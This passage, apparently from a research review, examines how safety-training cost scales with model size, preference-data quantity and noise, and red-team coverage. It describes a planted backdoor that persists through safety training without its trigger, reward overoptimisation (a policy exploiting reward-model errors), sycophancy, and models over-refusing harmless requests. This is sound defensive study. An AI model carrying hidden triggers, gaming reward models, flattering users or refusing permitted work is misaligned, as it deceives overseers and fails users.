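Whether safety training stays within budget as models grow depends on both the exponent $\alpha$ and how the budget grows. Canale assumes a safety budget proportional to the model's size, so the burden's share of the budget varies as $N^{\alpha-1}$. This share shrinks as models grow if $\alpha$ is below 1 and stays the same if $\alpha$ equals 1. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, a model ten times larger needs about 32 times the safety work on ten times the budget, so the share roughly triples with each tenfold increase in size until safety training uses the whole budget. Canale calls this last case alignment debt.

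If the budget grows as $N^{\beta}$, the safety work keeps up only when $\alpha$ is no greater than $\beta$. If the budget is fixed, $\beta$ is zero, and protection falls behind for any positive $\alpha$.

Canale estimated $\alpha$ from data published by Howe and colleagues, registering the analysis plan before looking at any outcome. The main analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two training runs each. The burden is the total defence compute, including the search for attacks, needed for the success rate of the 128-step attack to fall to 10 per cent and stay there at the next check. Accuracy on clean inputs also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

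All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. This was about 0.3 per cent of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03 per cent for the largest. Stricter or looser targets, weaker test attacks and other changes to the analysis gave exponents between 0.45 and 0.61. The other three tasks gave exponents of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, although the interval for the last was too wide to draw a conclusion.

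The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To spend similar compute on every model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest 60 rounds and the largest 5, so the attack grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this plausibly inflated the small models' compute figures, which would make the true exponent higher than 0.60. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the true exponent is above or below 0.60.

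### A frozen budget is a cut

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of defence compute to bring a spam classifier with 200 million weights to the 10 per cent target. With an exponent of 0.60, a successor with 2 billion weights needs $100 \times 10^{0.60}$ units, or about 400. If the developer still uses 100 units, it has in effect cut an adequate budget by 75 per cent. The interval around the exponent gives a requirement of between 260 and 600 units, so 100 units covers between 17 and 38 per cent of it.

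Keeping the safety budget fixed while models grow is effectively a cut, but it would not appear in the accounts, because the safety team has the same compute as last year and may run the same recipe. Based on the evidence from Howe and colleagues, the attack success rate would probably end up somewhat above 10 per cent rather than return to its untrained level, but the next model would start the same process from a worse position. After a hundredfold increase in model size, the fixed budget would cover about 6 per cent of the compute needed.

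A developer that instead kept safety training at a fixed share of pretraining compute would have two and a half times as much as the larger model needed. Canale estimates that the number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needs fewer than two-fifths as many. If the scarce resource is people who write or check examples, a budget that stays fixed as models grow could be more than enough.

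### Training on a weaker attack

Howe and colleagues also trained Pythia classifiers on the random-text attack and tested them with the gradient attack. The attack success rate on small models fell from above 95 per cent to below 75, while large models improved less. They suspect that the small models learned a simple rule, such as ignoring strange text at the end of an input, which does little for larger models already past that stage.

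In Canale's reanalysis, after training on the random attack, no model of any size reached the 10 per cent target against the gradient attack on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15 and 35 per cent. Canale could not estimate an exponent because no amount of training in the data met the target. The failure was not due to a lack of rounds, since the recipe for the random attack allowed up to 250, compared with 60 for the gradient attack.

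Robustness levelled off short of the target here, instead of collapsing as it did in the image classifiers. A developer who switches to the weak attack cannot recover the lost protection by using the savings to run more rounds.

Training on the strong attack also protected models of every size against the weaker, gradient-free search, roughly in proportion to how well it protected them against the strong attack. As with the image classifiers, the results suggest that it is better to shorten training than to weaken the attack, but Howe and colleagues did not compare the two at equal compute, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

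### Correcting other faults

Canale also ran a pilot with new training runs, on faults closer to those of a chatbot. It gave the same corrective training to the base versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The training left the pretrained weights frozen and changed only a small added component, an adapter. The pilot tested truthfulness (choosing the true answer to a question that invites a common mistake), stated dispositions (choosing the safe answer to questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has just stated).

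The models had to choose between two written answers. The burden was the number of training examples needed to reduce false answers to 10 per cent, risky answers to 5 per cent, or agreement with the user to 55 per cent, where 50 is chance. Training could not lower a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than two points. The table converts the results into compute and adds the spam result for comparison.

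| Fault to correct | Exponent | 95% interval | Compute needed at ten times the size | Part that a frozen budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.9 times | all |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 3.0 times | 33% |
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times | 25% |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 6.8 times | 15% |

The sycophancy figure includes two runs that Canale added later. The preregistered estimate was 0.89, but it relied on a single 72-billion-weight run that kept fluctuating around the target, and the two extra runs at that size reached it quickly. Canale leaves sycophancy unclassified with either figure. Untrained models agreed with the user more often as they grew, from 61 per cent of the time at the smallest size to 96 per cent at the largest. This trend is a poor guide to how many examples are needed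 to correct sycophancy, since that number did not rise with it.

Truthfulness appears to need the least training, in large part because of where the models started. The untrained 72-billion-parameter model gave false answers 12 per cent of the time and was already close to the target, while the smallest model started at 53 per cent. When Canale set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from about zero to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.

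The exponents also rose with model size. For models with at least 7 billion weights, they were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. At 72 billion, a curved fit put the local slope of both near 1, though the intervals were wide. Canale proves that the exponent rises in this way when a burden is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing term gradually dominates.

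For example, suppose the safety burden is $N^{0.5} + 0.01N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is model size relative to the smallest model. At size 1, the second term is about 1% of the total and the local exponent is about 0.5. At size 100, the two terms are equal and the local exponent is 1. A team that measured only sizes 1 and 10 would fit an exponent of 0.54 and budget 142 units for a model of size 10,000, which would need 10,100. If safety burdens behave like this, a budget based on experiments with small models could be far too low for a large one.

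A replication on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, again found exponents below 1 for truthfulness and dispositions. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, which includes 1.

The pilot's measure of burden excludes the work of discovering faults and evaluating models, which a developer would also have to do. Evaluation alone took between 45 and 71 per cent of the computing time for models with 3 billion weights or more. Some corrections also reduced other faults. Training for truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Dropping either kind of training could therefore weaken protection against the fault that the other targets.

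Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. All the faults come from two-choice questions, so some of the improvement may be adaptation to that format. The largest model has 72 billion weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token, so the number of weights is an unclear measure of their size.

### The backdoor that more training did not remove

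In the pilot's fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor in chat versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes up to 14 billion weights, so that a particular marker in the prompt made the model reply with a hostile phrase. Canale then safety-trained each model on harmless requests paired with the model's normal answers. In one condition the defender knew the marker and included it in half of the training prompts, and in the other no training prompt contained it.

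When the marker was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at all five model sizes, but when it was unknown, 4,096 examples, at least sixteen times as many, removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the backdoor still fired on most marked prompts at the end of training. For a defender who doesn't know the marker, a curve of backdoor removal against the number of examples would therefore be nearly flat at these sizes. In this experiment, knowing the marker mattered more than having more examples.

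This is the preprint's most striking result, but also one of its least well supported. Canale ran each condition only once per model size, with a single marker. The backdoor also sat in a frozen component that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it easier or harder to remove than a backdoor in a model's ordinary weights. Canale attributes the persistence to the setup and does not claim that hidden faults become harder to remove as models grow.

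### How many safety examples are enough?

A simpler form of safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with safe answers, mostly refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the number of these examples. They took 2,000 questions from an existing red-teaming dataset, had GPT-3.5 write safe responses and checked these by hand. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of the examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three open models on each mixture.

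A few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the training data, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard tests of ability. When more were added, the models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds, a problem that a test of harmful requests cannot detect. For this method, a team that can afford only a few hundred examples may be better off than one that adds thousands without checking for needless refusals.

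The curve does not always flatten so early. *SafeMERGE* (2025), a paper on preserving a model's safety during later fine-tuning, tests SafeInstruct, which also mixes safety examples into the training data. The models were chat versions of Llama, fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K) or medical questions (PubMedQA). The table gives harmfulness scores (lower is safer) on two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm followed by HEx-PHI.

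| Model and fine-tuning task | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 10.2 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 7.9 | 7.9 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 26.0 / 10.9 | 18.8 / 10.5 | 15.2 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.8 / 15.7 | 14.4 / 9.4 | 13.7 / 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 18.9 / 12.2 | 15.1 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 10.4 |

All eight harmfulness scores fall as the number of examples rises. They average 15.3 with 100 examples, 12.2 with 500 and 10.2 with 1,000, so cutting the examples from 1,000 to 100 raises the remaining harmfulness by about half. In six of the eight cases, each extra example helped less after the first 500, but in the other two, almost all the gain came between 500 and 1,000. Performance on the mathematical and medical tasks did not fall, and in most cases rose slightly.

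These scores show no sudden collapse between 100 and 1,000 examples, although three points per curve could miss one within a narrow range. Whether a few hundred examples are enough also depends on the model and task. With 100 examples, Llama 2 scored 10.2 on DirectHarm after training on mathematics and 26.0 after training on medicine, so a team that found 100 sufficient for one product could not assume the same for another.

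### Whether the protection carries over

Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on requests from sources other than the training questions, including hate speech and dangerous household advice, so the gains were not limited to familiar wording. But these were plain requests, and the evidence is less encouraging on the harder test of an attacker who searches for wording that defeats the training.

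Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models only on attacks placed at the end of the prompt. When they moved the hostile text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text went at the very beginning, no size was reliably protected, even after more rounds of the same training. A developer who saves money by training on one kind of attack could therefore be reassured by a smooth curve for that kind while having almost no protection against another.

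*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much compute an attacker has to use, reports that larger models do not gain equally against all types of attack. It also reports that robustness fell during later stages of training, and attributes this partly to preference training on a fixed set of comparisons that included few attacks. Canale's review of earlier work adds that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of a model's answer, and that ten harmful examples were enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a small amount of safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin a refusal, the model could score well on ordinary harmful requests while its safeguards remain easy to remove.

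## How much preference data can be cut before training on it stops helping?

A written safety example shows a model a good answer, while a preference comparison records only which of two answers a person liked better. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward-model quality, reports that postgraduates were paid 5 cents per comparison, each expected to take about 20 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take about 560 hours and cost $5,000. Comparisons needing a doctor or security specialist would cost far more.

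### From comparisons to a trained model

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fine-tune the language model on human-written answers and then optimise it against a reward model.

The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

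$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible overall, by minimising the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each choice. A reward model that has learned nothing gives every choice 50 per cent, so its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Only gaps between scores matter, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

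The policy is the language model being optimised. The simplest way to optimise it is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and the usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. It is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The divergence budget $K$ is the largest distance that the developer allows.

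A reward model's scores are only estimates, and a policy optimized hard enough for high scores will exploit their errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the answers that one small reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the reward model scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, although its true score was far lower.

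### Almost nothing below 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, as the judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer it scored higher in each pair. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the rest. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's true quality by the gold model's score.

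With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size hardly improved on chance, and optimising a policy against them gained little. Above 2,000, models of every size improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The range below 2,000 looks like the flat early part of an S-shaped curve.

A small dataset also means a short training run, so the small runs might have stopped too early. Gao and colleagues checked this by training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons.

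| Different comparisons | Passes | Loss on held-out pairs | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Extra training passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. A team with too few comparisons therefore cannot make up the shortage with more compute.

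In this experiment, larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons before training began to help, although one would expect them to because they start with more knowledge. According to a footnote, this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may come from the particular setup. The experiment also dates from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, so the 2,000 figure may be too high for a better pretrained model.

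### A smoother curve in 2026

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons with a divergence budget of $K$. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The proof assumes a simplified model with a very large number of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers are relevant to a given prompt. A policy chosen without information about the rewards gets the average reward, and the gain is the amount above that average.

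The divergence budget limits the gain because a policy that must stay near its starting point cannot concentrate on the few best answers. An inequality from information theory caps the gain at $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This cap is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit the gain for a different reason. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the average. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing among the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, of which there are about $2pM$. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Putting the two limits together gives

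$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes close to this ceiling. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer within its divergence budget. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the policy gets within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when the budgets are large. The result has the same form with noisy labels, because an answer's share of wins against many opponents still ranks it nearly correctly.

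They tested the law with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they tried values of $n$ up to 8,192 and kept the one with the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, and they report no threshold.

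Counting only the leading term, a team that cuts its comparisons from 300,000 to 30,000 keeps $\sqrt{\log 30{,}000 / \log 300{,}000}$, or 90 per cent, of the gain. A cut to 600 keeps 71 per cent. The elasticity of the gain with respect to the number of comparisons is about 0.04 at 300,000 and 0.08 at 600, a decline as gradual as any in adversarial training.

These percentages are only illustrative, because they can change a great deal with the intercept $a$ in the fitted curves, which have the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. If the reward model trained on 600 comparisons had produced no gain, a curve of the same form could still fit, but cutting the data from 300,000 to 30,000 comparisons would then remove a third of the gain instead of a tenth.

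### Why the two studies may differ

Better pretraining might explain the difference, though neither study tests this. A modern base model may already represent something close to "helpful answer", so that a few hundred comparisons are enough to teach it to use that representation, whereas the smallest GPT-3 proxies, with 3 million weights, had much more to learn. Label noise cannot explain the difference, because the main experiments in both studies used noiseless labels from a larger model.

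The measurements also differ. Gao and colleagues measured the loss on held-out pairs and the gold score at a fixed $n$ of 1,000, while Aouad and colleagues chose the best $n$ for each reward model. Such tuning tends to smooth a curve, and the tuned gain cannot be negative, since $n=1$ leaves the policy unchanged.

Finally, the 2026 study has little data in the range where the 2022 threshold lies. Its ten models were spaced evenly in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so only about three used 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and the smallest had taken a single training step on comparisons from two prompts. The fitted intercept could absorb a shallow floor, so the two results may not conflict. A team with only a few thousand comparisons can easily check where it stands by testing whether the loss on held-out pairs is clearly below 0.693, the loss from giving each option a 50% chance.

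### The cliff that appears when only the data are cut

The smooth law assumes that the developer reduces the divergence budget along with the data. For best-of-$n$ sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

$\alpha$ describes how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain as $d$ grows. This form was chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to $n=60{,}000$. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the policy is worse than before training.

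More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed a less clear pattern with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. The table uses invented values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to show how cutting data can affect the results. The last column assumes the developer keeps the $n$ that was best with the full dataset.

| Dataset | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Best $n$ | Gain at best $n$ | Gain if $n$ stays at 1,400 |
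|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Reduced | 0.90 | 0.24 | 90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Small | 0.80 | 0.32 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Very small | 0.75 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.38 | −0.47 |

A developer who retunes $n$ loses protection gradually. A developer who keeps the old setting loses little at first, then loses all protection, and eventually ends up with a policy worse than the untrained one. The reward model's score does not reveal this decline, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$ while true quality falls. Similarly, the collapsed image classifiers scored better on the tests that needed little compute as their robustness disappeared.

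Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$. Under their upper bound, a tenfold cut in comparisons lowers the recommended $K$ by 2.3, and under their construction by about half that. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this means dividing $n$ by three to ten. Their bound levels off but never falls when $K$ is too large, because the proof assumes the best possible estimate of each answer's reward, which gives an average score to any answer that nobody compared. Real reward models extrapolate, so if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to this kind of error.

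Reinforcement learning is probably more sensitive than best-of-$n$. Its fitted form is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence, and it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, a 10 per cent rise in $\beta$ moves the best divergence from about 55 to about 32. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a divergence budget tuned for one method is no guide to the other.

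Many developers add a penalty on divergence to the reward. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the true quality that the policy reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak in true quality, but it cannot replace missing comparisons.

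Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. That assumption may not hold if a team divides a fixed number of comparisons among the rounds, because each reward model would learn from fewer of them.

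### Fewer good comparisons or more poor ones

Some comparisons are more useful than others, so counting them is not enough. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked a reward model's benchmark score as they trained it on more public preference data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above that of their initial model, which they had trained on a small, carefully chosen set. When they filtered the pairs first, the score rose steadily. In the final run, after about 290,000 curated pairs, under 2 per cent of the training mixture, the model already outscored the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times its size.

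They also compared ways of using human annotators on similar sets of pairs, starting from a model that averaged 71.0 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each question needed raised the gain to 1.1, and a full protocol, in which they looked up facts and checked that code ran, raised it to 3.2. The sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first method may have added nothing. The full protocol surely took longer per pair, and the experiment did not compare equal amounts of working time.

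A team that can collect only a few human labels can choose which pairs of responses to label. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair and a reward model learns from those labels. When the reward model strongly disagrees with a label it was trained on, that label is probably wrong, so the program flips it. People then label pairs from the uncertain region next to the flipped pairs, and the cycle repeats. On a dataset of assistant conversations, human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs raised the reward model's agreement with human choices from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved agreement by only a sixteenth as much.

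The policy trained with these targeted labels beat the starting model 58.1 per cent of the time, according to a language-model judge, compared with 55.7 per cent for a policy trained on human labels for every pair. A policy trained on machine labels alone beat it 49.2 per cent of the time.

How Xu and colleagues used the labels mattered as much as which pairs they chose. They normally repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out machine labels that looked doubtful. Without either step, five rounds of human labelling raised agreement from 75.0 to only 75.8 per cent, the same as five rounds with no human labels. With both steps, agreement reached 87.7 per cent. They blamed the failure on wrong machine labels, which stayed in the training data and outweighed the few human ones.

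Choosing pairs during training can save more labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, used a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty to pick informative pairs, and updated both the reward model and the language model as the choices came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. The paper's claim that a million labels would match a billion is an extrapolation. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated a tournament that paired items whose order was uncertain. It ranked 100 items with fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. However, ranking 100 fixed items is much easier than scoring answers to new prompts. Both methods also need annotators available throughout,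 so a team that can pay for only one batch of labels before training starts can't use them.

Selecting from data that people have already labelled saves compute but no human time. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from training on a selected 30 per cent of the comparisons than on the full set. The selection favoured pairs on which judgments of separate qualities agreed. In one widely used dataset, nearly 30 per cent of samples contained an explicit conflict between these judgments.

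### Rushed annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless annotator as someone who judges some pairs properly and flips a coin for the rest. Half of the coin flips are wrong on average, so if the proper judgments are always right, an error rate of 30 per cent means the annotator guessed on 60 per cent of the pairs.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how errors in preference labels affect the trained policy. Each extra 10 points of error lowered the policy's performance by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30 per cent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 per cent. At 45 per cent the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons with the baseline. With completely random labels it lost more than half, so training on them made the policy worse.

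Simple arithmetic suggests why the loss accelerates. When errors are independent, a label with error rate $\varepsilon$ carries roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a perfect one. That is 64 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent, 16 per cent at 30 and 4 per cent at 40. A team that halves the time per comparison can collect twice as many, but if errors rise from 10 to 30 per cent, the larger set carries half as much information. If the 2,000-comparison threshold moved in the same proportion, it would be 12,500 for labels with 30 per cent errors, but this is a guess.

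The results are similar when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40 per cent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy on held-out preferences from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, so the flipped labels removed about three-fifths of the improvement from training. A modified version of DPO scored 58.8 per cent with the same share of labels flipped.

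Some kinds of error do less damage. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and still found slow, roughly logarithmic growth. But they drew the noise from the Bradley–Terry formula, which mostly flips labels on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Distracted annotators can also mislabel pairs that differ clearly in quality, which this kind of noise rarely does.

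Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a larger dataset does not average them out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common failures in collecting preferences, since hurried people judge by superficial features instead of reading carefully. If they tend to pick the longer or more confident answer, more of their labels will only reinforce that habit in the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions systematically shift an annotator's judgments during a session, and that the shift carries over into the trained model.

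Checking completion times and letting annotators answer "unsure" cost little. The choice of reward model can also help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models trained as ordinary classifiers degraded less than Bradley–Terry models as labelling errors increased, but that Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

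### Rare harms with no comparisons

The average gain over many prompts can decline smoothly while some kinds of prompt lose their entire gain, as in the earlier example of ten harm categories. The proof by Aouad and colleagues shows how this could happen with preference data. In their formula, $pM$ is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. The table applies the formula to a single category of request, with a divergence budget large enough not to affect the result.

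| Relevant comparisons | Ceiling on the gain, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |

Cutting the expected number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to 100 lowers the ceiling by only a sixth, but cutting it from 1 to 0.1, where most datasets contain none, lowers it by three-fifths. The same tenfold cut therefore lowers the ceiling much more for rare requests than for common ones. If one comparison in 10,000 concerns a particular biological hazard, a random set of 200,000 contains about 20 such comparisons. A set of 20,000 contains about two, with a 14 per cent chance of none, and in a set of 2,000 the chance of none is 82 per cent.

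This is inferred from theory, not measured. Real reward models generalise between topics, so comparisons about chemical hazards may teach something about biological ones, which would make the ceiling too pessimistic. But a few relevant comparisons may also help less than the formula allows. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, human labels had almost no effect when the team neither repeated them nor removed doubtful machine labels.

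A developer who has to cut can avoid the worst of this by keeping every comparison in the rare, dangerous categories instead of cutting at random. There are so few of these comparisons that keeping them would cost very little, and repeating them in training could give them more weight against the common ones. Written refusals could cover some of the gaps, since a few hundred safety examples were enough to help in fine-tuning. The developer would also need to measure the reward model's accuracy separately in each of those categories, using held-out comparisons taken from the same small supply.

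## How many failures does a smaller red team miss?

A red team has the same difficulty with rare harms as a preference dataset, because a small sample usually contains no example of them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on opening red-teaming to the public, concludes from existing practice that red teams mainly want coverage, although it finds no coherent theory behind their work. Probability theory offers a simple model to begin with. Suppose that each query sets off a given type of failure with probability $p$, whatever the other queries were. All $n$ queries miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

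$$P(\text{found in } n \text{ queries}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure type occurs once in 10,000 queries, a search has a 10 per cent chance of finding it with 1,000 queries, 63 per cent with 10,000 and 95 per cent with 30,000. The chance of finding each type follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the number of queries on a logarithmic scale. The sum of these curves gives the expected number of types found.

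### The same cut by different measures

A hypothetical model has 1,110 types of failure. Ten are common, each occurring in 1 in 100 queries, 100 are uncommon (1 in 10,000 each) and 1,000 are rare (1 in a million each). If no query triggers more than one type, the model fails on 11.1 per cent of queries, and the common types account for about nine-tenths of those failures.

| Queries | Types found | Share of failure probability covered | Chance that the next query fails in a new way |
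|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 742 | 99.7% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 205 | 99% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 96% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 91% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 7 | 57% | 4.8% |

A red team that cuts its search from 10,000 queries to 1,000 misses three-quarters of the failure types it would have found. The share of failure probability covered falls by only five percentage points, because the smaller search still finds all ten common types. The chance that the next query fails in an unfamiliar way doubles. The cut can therefore be accurately described as severe or mild, depending on the measure. A further cut to 100 queries is severe by any of these measures, because the team then misses about four of the common types.

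The table leaves out how much harm each failure does. If each rare failure did 1,000 times as much damage as a more common one, rare types would account for 90 per cent of the expected damage. The team would find the failure types behind about 10 per cent of all expected damage with 10,000 queries and 9 per cent with 1,000. The cut would make little difference, but only because even 10,000 queries find very few of the rare types.

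Rare types of failure also occur often once enough people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that an evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, each rare type in the example would occur about 1,000 times daily.

### Failures seen only once

The table depends on knowing every probability, and a real red team knows none of them. The team does know how often each failure turned up, and it can learn a lot from the types that turned up exactly once, called singletons. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimator is

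$$P(\text{next query shows a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of singletons. It works because a type with probability $p$ is a singleton with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives the sum of $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The expected probability of the types that the search missed is the sum of $p(1-p)^n$, which is almost the same.

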